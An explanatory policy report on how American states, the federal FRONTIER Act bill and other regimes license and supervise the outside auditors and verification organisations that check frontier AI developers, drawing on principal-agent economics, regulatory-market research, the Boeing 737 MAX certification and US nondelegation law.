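# How governments supervise the outside bodies that license or audit AI developers

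## Who checks the checkers, and what the law now requires

A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws call them frontier developers and usually identify them by the computing power they use in training, with an added revenue or spending test for the largest firms. Several legislatures want someone other than the developer to check whether it controls the risks of its models and follows the safety rules it has published. Some recent American laws and bills give this job to an outside body, such as an audit firm or a testing organisation, rather than to government officials. The state then has to check that the outside body is competent and does the work.

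A delegated body is an organisation, public or private, outside the central ministry that licenses, audits or tests developers under authority or recognition from the state. The supervising authority is the government office that admits delegated bodies, monitors them and can remove them. American bills and one Californian law use the term "independent verification organization" (IVO) for an outside body that assesses AI developers or their models.

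### From legislature to developer

In the chain of supervision, a legislature gives powers to a supervising authority, the authority admits delegated bodies, and a delegated body examines the developer. The FRONTIER Act is a useful example because it sets out each of these steps, although it is still a bill before the US House of Representatives.

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing and overseeing IVOs, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the Under Secretary to charge large developers a fee, but it ties the fee to the cost of registering developers, not the cost of overseeing auditors. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, would report to Congress every year on the IVO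 market and on how independent IVOs are of the AI industry.

The Under Secretary licenses each IVO and can revoke its licence. The IVO must report at least once every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time so that the developer cannot read the finished version first.

The IVO has a right of access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. It can recommend changes to remedy deficiencies, but it cannot fine anyone or stop a model. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who may then suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. A developer that breached its verification duties would face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per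 day, and one that defied an emergency order would face up to $10 million.

So the state sanctions developers directly rather than through the auditor. Funding, however, comes from the bottom of the chain, because the developer hires and pays the IVO that is supposed to examine it.

The links also depend on each other. A developer in the bill's top tier need not retain an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take on the work. If the supervising authority were slow, or no applicant were good enough, this duty would not begin.

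### Licensing a developer, auditing it and supervising the auditor

Public debate tends to run these activities together, and they differ a good deal in what the state has to know and decide.

Licensing a developer means making its activity unlawful without the state's permission. The United States has no such regime for AI models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government early access to their models for up to 30 days. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Some members of Congress want to go further. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes a proposal by Representative Pramila Jayapal for a true developer's licence, in the form of a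 federal charter that AI companies would have to renew every ten years. A bill by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler comes close to licensing individual models. The National Security Agency would review each covered model before release, and deployment would generally depend on the developer adopting the agency's recommendations, although the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

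Registration is similar to a licence but much weaker. Illinois will forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The federal FRONTIER Act has a similar rule, with a penalty of $10,000 a day. Its disclosure statement would consist of names, addresses, owners and contact details, so a developer with reckless safety practices could still fill it in correctly.

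An audit is a structured outside check that ends in a report. A compliance audit checks whether a developer follows its own published framework, the document that sets out how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Even if the auditor does this perfectly, a company with a lax framework can pass by following it. An assessment of adequacy is more demanding, because the assessor must decide whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. The FRONTIER Act contains both. Its test of adequacy is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which requires a judgement about probabilities and values that a checklist cannot settle.

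To supervise an auditor, the authority checks whether the firm has qualified staff, whether it has a financial stake in the outcome, and whether its reports would hold up if somebody repeated the work. Repeating part of an audit is called a back-check. A state can avoid supervising auditors by supervising AI directly, as the European Union largely does for general-purpose models through the European Commission's AI Office.

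### The principal-agent problem

Auditors need supervision because of what economists call the principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, but cannot see how hard the agent works or assume that the agent wants the same result.

Suppose a developer pays an audit firm $2 million a year for a report that the law requires (the figures are invented). A thorough audit costs the firm $1.5 million in staff time. A quick one, in which staff read whatever the developer hands them and talk to a few managers, costs $500,000, so the firm makes $1 million more by cutting corners. Either way, the firm signs a report to the supervising authority that the developer has substantially complied, and the authority can't tell from the report which kind of audit took place.

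Now suppose that the authority can withdraw the firm's licence and that this would cost the firm $10 million in future profits. If the chance of discovery is 5 per cent, the expected loss is $500,000 and the quick audit still pays. The firm's calculation changes only when the chance of discovery passes 10 per cent. In general, cutting corners pays whenever

saving from the quick audit > chance of discovery × cost of the sanction.

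Auditors can also gain from being lenient. An auditor that reports serious faults may lose the contract next year, so even one that has done the work carefully has a reason to describe its findings mildly. A supervising authority can raise the expected penalty for this by checking more of the work or by making the sanction larger. Larger sanctions have a limit, though, because if only two or three firms can audit a frontier developer, each may reasonably doubt that the authority would ever remove it.

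The problem is worse in AI than in, say, lift inspection, for two reasons. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient auditor and a strict one can have identical records for years. There is also little agreement on what a good audit consists of. At a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association argued that lawmakers should first define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association represents technology companies, which have an interest in delay, but the point still holds, because an authority that suspects a poor audit needs a standard to judge it against.

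Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, told the same panel that Utah's lawmakers are weighing how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors. The compliance audit rules in the FRONTIER Act bill prohibit the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and prohibit payment that depends on the result. These rules address the cruder forms of the conflict, but not the auditor's hope of being rehired.

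A legislature, in turn, cannot easily see whether its supervising authority is diligent. An authority that deals every day with the same few firms may come to serve their interests, which is known as capture. The FRONTIER Act's annual report on the IVO market is an attempt to give Congress its own view. The report would cover the auditors' independence from the industry but, according to the summary, not the Under Secretary's.

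### The law in December 2026

| Measure | Status | Outside check on developers | State control over the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Annual independent audit from 1 January 2028 | Conditions on independence and experience |
| California, SB 813 | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Voluntary | Designation of IVOs; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
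| California, AB 1405 | Confirm in the legislature's record | No audit mandate | Registry of auditors |
| New York, RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | No audit mandate | None over auditors |
| Virginia, SB 384 | Enacted | None | Study of an IVO framework |
| Federal, FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Pending in the House | Annual audit for large developers; IVO assessment for very large ones | Federal licence for IVOs |

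Illinois is the only state that will require an outside audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Act on 6 July 2026, and from 1 January 2028 a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks. The auditor must report whether the developer complied, recommend improvements and assess its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real power. DLA Piper points out that the Act does not define "internal controls", which leaves auditors some discretion over how thoroughly to examine them. The developer then sends a redacted copy of the report to the state's Attorney General and its emergency management agency. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations.

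The gap in the Illinois scheme is in the state's supervision of auditors. The Act covers the auditor's independence, experience and access to material, but DLA Piper's account mentions no office that approves auditors in advance or can bar one that does poor work. By that account, the developer is the first to decide whether its auditor meets the conditions.

California's approach is nearly the reverse of Illinois's. Under SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency will run a voluntary framework for IVOs, so no developer has to hire one. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* lists requirements for expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies under assessment, along with working groups to identify safety standards. The agency's criteria are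 due by 1 January 2028, about when Illinois will start requiring developers to use auditors, although nobody vouches for auditors there. A developer could in principle give its Illinois audit to an IVO that California has designated, which would go some way to combining Illinois's audit requirement with California's vetting.

California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of auditors. McNerney's announcement covers only SB 813, so anyone relying on AB 1405 would need to confirm its final status with the legislature. A registry is a light form of control because it tells the public which firms are registered without showing that they are competent.

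New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires safety disclosures and incident reports and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. It does not require an audit, so the office will supervise developers directly, based on what they disclose. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, similarly relies on disclosure. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Virginia's SB 384 goes least far, directing state officials to evaluate whether an IVO framework would be feasible and what effects it would have.

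These state laws stand for now. The federal government has spent a year trying to override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists three attempts, none of them a statute: an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission.

### The FRONTIER Act

H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, could change this. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, and four other members.

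It sorts companies into three tiers, and each tier carries the duties of those below it. A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and it must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. It must also publish a framework, register, and pay for an annual compliance audit. A very large frontier developer had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same period, and only this tier has to retain a licensed IVO. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not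 lower them. If it became possible to train a dangerous model with less computing power or money than the thresholds specify, Congress would have to pass another Act to bring its developer within the law.

The tiers matter for supervision because only one of the two kinds of outside checker, the IVO, needs a federal licence. To get it, the IVO has to satisfy the Under Secretary about its independence and methods. The section on annual compliance audits requires only a third party with "demonstrated competence" and no financial tie to the developer. A company with $2 billion of AI spending and modest revenues would thus have an auditor that no authority had approved, much as in Illinois.

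CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported on 15 September that OpenAI supported parts of the bill, the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment. Two days later Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in the Energy and Commerce Committee when the House returned in November. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that he also said the parts of his AI package could be combined in time for a floor vote in December.

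No hearing or floor vote on the bill had been reported by 3 December 2026. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. On 19 November she released an outline of the new version, which would expand independent verification, let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, and set up an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

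The largest change in the November outline is that federal law would be a floor, so more protective state laws would survive. As introduced, the bill would forbid states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary of that version names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. Had Congress passed it quickly, the Illinois audit requirement might have ended before the first audit took place. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, is drafting a testing and auditing bill that would also set a floor, and it may compete with Trahan's. A floor is also hard to apply, because someone must decide whether, for example, a yearly audit by an unlicensed firm protects the public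 more or less than a federal regime that leaves some companies out.

Those following the issue don't seem to expect legislation soon. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain, with one party controlling Congress and the other the White House. Keith reports that at the panel on 1 December, two of the three speakers doubted that Congress would enact a comprehensive AI law within a year, and the third questioned how comprehensive any legislation would be.

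### Voluntary commitments

Until the Illinois duty begins in 2028, outside audits of frontier developers in the United States depend on companies' promises. The broadest of these is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. NDTV Profit lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

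The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. An overseer could embarrass a company that ignored its promise, which may matter to firms that want the government's goodwill. The accord covers the auditor's relations with the company, but leaves the state to rely on persuasion. It gives no official the legal power to make a signatory hire a competent auditor, hand over the auditor's report or replace an auditor whose work is poor.

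The pledges to embed evaluators are narrower. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to pace the development of frontier AI. He proposed, among other things, placing third-party evaluators inside the companies, and Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported that month.

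An evaluator who works inside a developer may well see more than an auditor who visits once a year, which would answer a common complaint about outside checks. But this does little to help the state supervise evaluators. Unless a contract or statute provides otherwise, the company chooses the evaluator, decides what the evaluator may see and publish, and can end the arrangement at any time. A company's own pledge also gives a supervising authority no way to find out how thorough the evaluator is.

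## Choosing what to delegate and what the state must keep

A government that wants more than a company's promise must decide how much of the checking its own officials will do. At one extreme, officials examine every developer themselves, and at the other, they keep a list of private firms that developers need not use. The arrangements below run from the most state involvement to the least, and most countries will mix them.

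### Five arrangements, from ministry to register

Under direct licensing, a ministry or agency decides case by case whether a developer may go ahead. The state needs a written test, enough staff to apply it to every applicant, and the will to refuse a company with a popular product. China comes closest to this for generative AI. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) traces its regime to a 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms. (Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which such rules would cover.) The regulation created a registry in which providers disclose the type of algorithm they run, how it operates, and a self-assessment of its safety and security. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" have also had to complete a security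 assessment and register. In practice, companies do both before they open a chatbot to the public, so registration works as a permit.

A Chinese standards committee has set numerical requirements for these duties. The developer compiles a library of at least 10,000 keywords, a bank of at least 2,000 questions for testing generated content, and two banks of at least 500 questions each, one for questions the model should refuse and one for questions it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. Officials can apply this test quickly, but it mostly measures whether a chatbot avoids forbidden topics, and a model could pass it while still giving a skilled user real help with a cyberattack. The developer also builds the question banks, so the state still relies on the company for much of its evidence.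 Hadfield and Clark add that Chinese law makes companies maintain an internal Communist Party organisation, which gives the state a direct view of their work. A democracy would not gain that view by copying the registry.

An arm's-length agency does similar work, but the government only funds it and appoints its leaders and does not direct it day to day. This makes it harder for a minister to get a favoured company approved without proper scrutiny. However, the state has to give the agency a secure budget, its own engineers and its own legal powers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members the president appoints and the Senate confirms, licenses reactors and keeps inspectors at the plants. The operator's staff help to collect evidence on a plant's cybersecurity, but the commission itself judges that evidence.

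In the third arrangement, a public body keeps the decisions and hires outside experts for work it cannot do itself. The European Union does this with general-purpose AI models. Its AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise the companies that provide them, which the Commission exercises through its AI Office. Providers don't need a licence before release. A provider whose model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ computing operations, must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, and assess and reduce its risks. The AI Office can demand documents. If these don't show whether the provider has complied, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself through the provider's interface or source code. It may appoint independent experts to do this for it, including members of a scientific panel that advises it and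 can alert it to risks. The Commission then decides whether to require safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Appointing outside experts requires fewer in-house specialists than direct licensing, but the AI Office still needs staff who can ask experts the right questions and judge their answers. The Office also has to notice a problem before it appoints anyone, because the provider makes the first assessment of its own model.

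Licensed private verifiers do more of the work, because they both collect the evidence and judge it. The United States approves radio-frequency devices such as wireless routers this way, with private certification bodies examining the devices under the supervision of public authorities. This works tolerably well because the devices are numerous, the tests are standard, and a faulty router rarely endangers anyone but its owner. The FRONTIER Act bill would use the same arrangement for its IVOs, whose tests are much less settled.

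A voluntary register or framework is the least demanding option. The state publishes criteria, admits the firms that meet them and lets developers decide whether to use one. The EU has run such a scheme for environmental management since the 1990s. Companies join by choice, an accredited verifier checks each company's environmental statement, and a public authority adds the company to a register. California's SB 813 will do something similar for AI. The obvious weakness is that careless companies do not join, so the state learns least about the developers it has most reason to worry about.

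### A licence that refuses nobody

The name of an arrangement is a poor guide to how much the state decides under it. Under section 4(k) of the FRONTIER Act, for example, a large frontier developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with the Under Secretary and paid a fee. The duty would begin a year after enactment or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. This is a licence in form, since the activity is unlawful without the filing.

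Most of the detail in the statement concerns ownership. A privately held company must identify everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, or did so in the previous five years. The threshold for a publicly traded company is 50 per cent, so most publicly traded companies would have no owner to name. The company renews the statement every year, or sooner if a model changes hands or the information changes materially, and the Under Secretary publishes a list of those who have filed.

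Nothing in section 4(k) lets the Under Secretary refuse or cancel a complete statement. The filing also isn't tied to the bill's other requirements. A developer whose auditor had found serious breaches of its safety framework could still renew its registration. So could one that had never hired an auditor, though it would face penalties under other provisions. A developer breaks the registration rule only if it files nothing, files something false or pays late.

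The penalty is also small. At $10,000 a day, a company that ignored the duty to register for a year would owe $3.65 million, roughly 1 per cent of the minimum average annual AI spending that makes a company a large developer. The U.S. House of Representatives bill also has a general penalty of up to $1 million a day for violating any part of section 4, but it does not specify whether this applies to unregistered developers. The Attorney General could in any case ask a court to order compliance, which a company would probably take more seriously than the daily fine.

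Registration still has some value because it tells the government who trains frontier models, who owns them and whom to call in an emergency. But the FRONTIER Act's demanding test is for the verifiers, since the Under Secretary must find every element of an IVO's assessment plan adequate before licensing the IVO. The state would therefore judge in depth whether a verifier is fit to assess developers, but leave the verifier to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Whether this is the right division depends on which parts of the work a private body can do well.

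### Dividing an audit into parts

An audit of a frontier developer involves very different jobs, from checking that a named manager is in charge of risk to testing whether a model can help make a weapon. A state can give these jobs to different people. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) offers the most careful method for dividing them. It compares nine auditing regimes, nearly all of them American, in fields such as aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software and company accounts, to find the conditions under which public bodies do the work themselves.

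They first split every audit into three stages that different bodies can carry out: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In a benchmark test, for example, somebody chooses or writes the questions, somebody runs the model on them, and somebody decides whether the score is acceptable and whether more tests are needed.

The procedure for choosing the auditor also has three steps, starting with what the researchers call criticality. An audit is critical when the potential harm to outsiders is severe, the risks are uncertain, a developer's claims are costly to verify, and the information involved is sensitive. The researchers used rough proxies for these factors. They measured uncertainty by the length of the relevant international standards and the share still under development, and sensitivity by the government's own classification of documents. If criticality is high,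 the auditor should be a public body or be appointed by one. A developer should choose its own auditor only where the risks are well understood and the test is standardised.

The state next considers efficiency, which depends on who already has the staff, skills and access for the audit, or could acquire them at reasonable cost, and on how many audits there will be. A public agency could never examine every model of wireless router, but frontier AI has only a few developers, so a slow and thorough public auditor is less of an obstacle.

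The last step is to match the audit to an auditor. Public bodies are the most independent, but they cannot easily add staff when demand rises. Government-appointed auditors have an incentive to please the government by doing good work, but tendering for them takes time. Developer-selected auditors are flexible but tend to be lenient. The developer's own staff know the product best but are the least independent.

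Under this method, a public body working with experts it has appointed would test whether a model can help somebody build a biological weapon. The possible harm is extreme, nobody knows quite how to measure it, and a detailed report of the results could itself guide misuse. A thorough test may also need access to the model's inner workings (white-box access), or at least to more than an ordinary user sees (grey-box access), and there would be few such tests. Stein and colleagues suggest that senior people from the developer might join the public body's team. A private firm under public supervision can check whether the developer follows its own emergency protocol, because the check relies on interviews and documents, other industries have done it for years, and the findings are unlikely to help an attacker. The same applies to most security audits and to black-box tests, which use only a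 model's inputs and outputs.

The approach usefully makes a government explain why it is delegating something. But its evidence concerns how industries divide the work, and Stein and colleagues state that they did not measure whether any of the nine regimes was effective. They assume that a regime works better when the auditor's characteristics fit the conditions of the industry. Public bodies may be heavily involved in nuclear safety because this prevents accidents, or because the industry developed under the influence of the weapons programme, and nine cases cannot separate the two explanations.

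The method's result also depends mostly on a political judgment about how severe and uncertain AI risks are. It gives public bodies the leading role if the risks are both, but Stein and colleagues describe the degree of risk as debated. A government that thought catastrophe far-fetched could follow the same steps and hand nearly everything to private firms.

In several of the regimes, including medical products and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, public bodies learned from continued access to companies' information, wrote more standardised guidelines, and over time let private auditors take over some of the work. This suggests that a state should do the difficult tests itself at first and delegate them once it knows what a good test looks like. The FRONTIER Act would reverse this order, since applicants for an IVO licence would bring their own methods and the Under Secretary would decide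 whether these were adequate.

### The case for competing verifiers

Those who favour that order make the serious argument that governments are bad at inventing tests. Hadfield and Clark think AI regulation lacks both technical capacity and democratic accountability. In their view, legislatures and agencies cannot turn broad aims into precise requirements as fast as the technology changes. Governments therefore rely on industry standards bodies, which settle questions of value, such as what counts as unfair bias, without answering to voters.

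Their remedy is a regulatory market. The government sets the outcome it wants and licenses several private regulators that can show they achieve it. Every company in the industry must buy the services of one of these regulators, but can choose which one and switch later. The regulators compete on cost and convenience, and the government checks their results and suspends or revokes the licences of those that fall short. Since a regulator can make money from a better test, investors have a reason to fund its development. The two authors doubt that government engineers would ever have the same incentives, even if the state could afford to hire them.

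Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the IVO model and lobbies for it, makes much the same case for the FRONTIER Act. It praises the bill for setting one public standard and leaving verifiers free to improve their methods. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects that engineers from AI companies, insurance specialists and staff from government AI institutes would leave their jobs to set up verification firms. He also argues that no developer would want a verifier known to be slow or incompetent. That may be true, but a developer might also favour a verifier that finds very little, so this commercial pressure would improve speed more reliably than rigour.

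The first difficulty with the model is that it relies on outcomes. Hadfield and Clark's clearest example is self-driving cars, where a government could count the accidents under each private regulator and withdraw a regulator's licence if the vehicles it oversees crashed too often. Catastrophic misuse of AI is too rare for a government to judge regulators this way.

In one example of a regulatory market, private firms test frontier models for bioweapon risk. The government sets a date by which developers must hire a licensed testing firm, and an expert group decides which firms qualify. The group judges whether a firm's testing "warrants high confidence" that a model would not add to the ability of non-state actors to produce biological toxins, and it revises its view as methods improve. This seems sensible, but the group would have no outcome to measure, so it would have to judge the quality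 of the firms' methods. To do that well, it would need much of the expertise that the market was meant to spare the state from acquiring.

The other difficulty is that private regulators may have little incentive to be thorough. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) tests regulatory markets with evolutionary game theory, which models how successful strategies spread through a population. Each private regulator chooses whether to invest in good detection tools. AI companies see that choice before deciding how safely to behave, and some will be careful only if their regulator can catch them. A thorough regulator costs more to run, so without government intervention, regulators in the model choose low quality even when society would gain from high quality.

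The way the government tries to correct this matters. Suppose that thorough work costs a regulator one unit more than careless work, and that the government pays a bounty of three units for each unsafe developer caught (the figures are invented, but the logic follows the model). Developers behave well in front of a thorough regulator, so it catches nobody and loses one unit. A careless regulator also catches nobody but breaks even, so regulators drift towards carelessness. Now suppose that the government instead pays three units to every regulator except those it finds to have missed unsafe behaviour. A thorough regulator keeps two units after costs, while a careless one keeps three unless the government discovers what it missed. Thorough work therefore earns more on average only if the government's chance of discovery is above one in three.

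Bova and colleagues recommend payments of this second type, which they call vigilant incentives. With these payments, the regulatory market in their model did better than direct government regulation at reducing risk without slowing down harmless projects. This supports Hadfield and Clark, though the model assumes 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, and frontier AI has far fewer of both. The result also depends on the government being able to find failures that its verifiers missed, which it could not do if it delegated the testing and dismantled its own capacity.

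The advocates more or less accept this. Hadfield and Clark say that governments need enough technical skill to evaluate private regulators and to make the threat of losing a licence credible. King wants Congress to invest heavily in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, and notes that an earlier draft of the legislation would have authorised $100 million a year for it. Fathom wants government to be able to make companies close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. Like Stein and colleagues, they all want a technically competent public body, but the two sides differ over whether it should run the most dangerous tests itself or judge the firms that do.

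I think the case for using the market is stronger for routine, repeatable tests, because a supervisor can rerun a sample and see which firm's results hold up. The case for keeping the work in public hands is stronger for tests of catastrophic capabilities, where neither results nor accidents can discipline a poor verifier. However, the history of aviation gives some reason to doubt that public bodies would hold on to work they had decided to keep, which weakens that case.

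### The Boeing 737 MAX

Stein and colleagues list aviation among the fields where public bodies are heavily involved at every stage of an audit. That was formally true when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor.

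The FAA has long let private individuals certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing held an Organization Designation Authorization, under which it selected and paid the employees who checked for the FAA whether Boeing's designs met federal safety rules. FAA engineers could keep any part of the work they considered new or critical and delegate it later once they were comfortable with it.

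The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated most of the certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing itself. The US Transportation Department's Inspector General, who investigated the certification in reports of 2020 and 2021, found that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of 87 plans, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 per cent. The share grew plan by plan as the project went on, not through a single decision by Congress or the head of the agency.

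The software at fault was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could move the horizontal part of the tail without a command from the pilot. Boeing had told the FAA that MCAS modified an existing system, would operate only in rare conditions at high speed, and would move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. According to the Inspector General, Boeing did not submit certification documents describing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. The agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS until after the first crash.

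A September 2020 report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but none reported it to the agency. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their technical experts at Boeing's urging on other safety questions. This complicates the case for preferring public auditors, because the FAA's engineers were sometimes right and their managers still sided with the company.

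Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Before the FAA delegates the review of a safety assessment, it must now validate the manufacturer's assumptions about pilot reactions on which the assessment relies. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can manoeuvre an aircraft without the pilot's command. They select the individuals who act on the FAA's behalf, but the FAA approves those individuals and assigns its own staff to advise them. A manager who interferes with these individuals' work can face a penalty. The Act restricted delegation but did not end it, which reflects how much the agency had come to depend on Boeing's engineers.

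The FAA took back from Boeing the job of issuing each finished aircraft's airworthiness certificate, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. In January 2024 a manufacturing fault caused a panel to blow out of a 737 MAX in flight over Oregon. The next month, an expert panel required by the 2020 Act reported that Boeing employees still had reason to fear retaliation for raising safety concerns. The FAA nevertheless renewed Boeing's authorization for three years from June 2025, and at the end of September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates again, with the company and the agency alternating weeks.

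Unlike Boeing's delegates, an IVO would be a separate firm with no financial stake in the developer, so the Boeing case is stronger evidence against letting companies certify themselves than against outside verifiers. Either arrangement could still leave the overseer uninformed about important changes. MCAS became dangerous after Boeing changed it, when the FAA had already formed its view of the system, and AI developers change their models far more often than Boeing changes its aircraft. The FRONTIER Act requires a new transparency report only for a "substantial modification". The Under Secretary would write the criteria for that, but the developer would be the first to apply them. A developer that wrongly considered a change minor would have no reason to report it, and because IVO reports are due only every six months, the verifier might not learn of the change until long after release.

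### Decisions to keep

Constitutional limits may oblige a particular state to keep more than this, but the evidence supports keeping at least the following decisions in public hands:

- How much catastrophic risk is acceptable in return for a model's benefits. Verifiers can estimate the risk, but they have no mandate to accept it on the public's behalf.
- Which developers and models the rules cover, and which changes to a model require a new examination. Boeing's control over what the FAA learned about MCAS shows the danger of leaving this to the developer.
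- Who may act as a verifier, and when to remove one.
- The final judgement on tests of the most dangerous capabilities, at least until the methods are standard enough for someone else to repeat them. Outside experts can help to run the tests, as the EU's law allows.
- What to check at first hand, and how often. Bova and colleagues' result depends on the government finding some of the failures that private verifiers miss.
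- Whether to restrict a model or withdraw it from use, and what penalty a developer should pay.
- Any increase in the share of work that the state delegates. A named official should approve it in advance and give reasons, so that a third of the work cannot become 87 per cent without anyone having chosen that figure.

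## Legal limits on handing public power to outside bodies

The law may require a government to make some of these decisions itself, however much it trusts private verifiers. Constitutions give public power to people whom voters can remove and courts can correct. Voters do not choose an audit firm, and the firm may have its own interest in the result. Courts in several legal systems therefore let a government delegate public power to an outside body only if a public authority supervises that body and can overrule it. A developer that dislikes an auditor's findings can use this rule to challenge the whole scheme, by arguing that nobody in government controls the auditor.

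### Private bodies in American law

The US Congress may leave an agency to fill in the details of a law if the law contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. A separate rule, the private nondelegation doctrine, lets a private body help an agency regulate, but not regulate on its own. In 1936, the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let certain coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of the industry, including firms whose interests conflicted with theirs. In 1940, it upheld a replacement statute that let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices, which a government agency then approved, rejected or changed.

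The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises services for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Each quarter a private non-profit company projects the fund's expenses and adds up the companies' revenue forecasts. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses these figures to set the share of revenue each company must pay, which was 25.2 per cent in early 2022. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that the non-profit was in effect setting the charge.

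The justices rejected the challenge by six votes to three. The FCC appoints the non-profit's directors, approves its budget and reconsiders any decision that someone appeals. The non-profit may not make policy, and its projections have no effect until the FCC approves them. The challengers argued that the FCC nearly always approved them. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that it was enough that the agency's consent was required, "regardless of how freely given".

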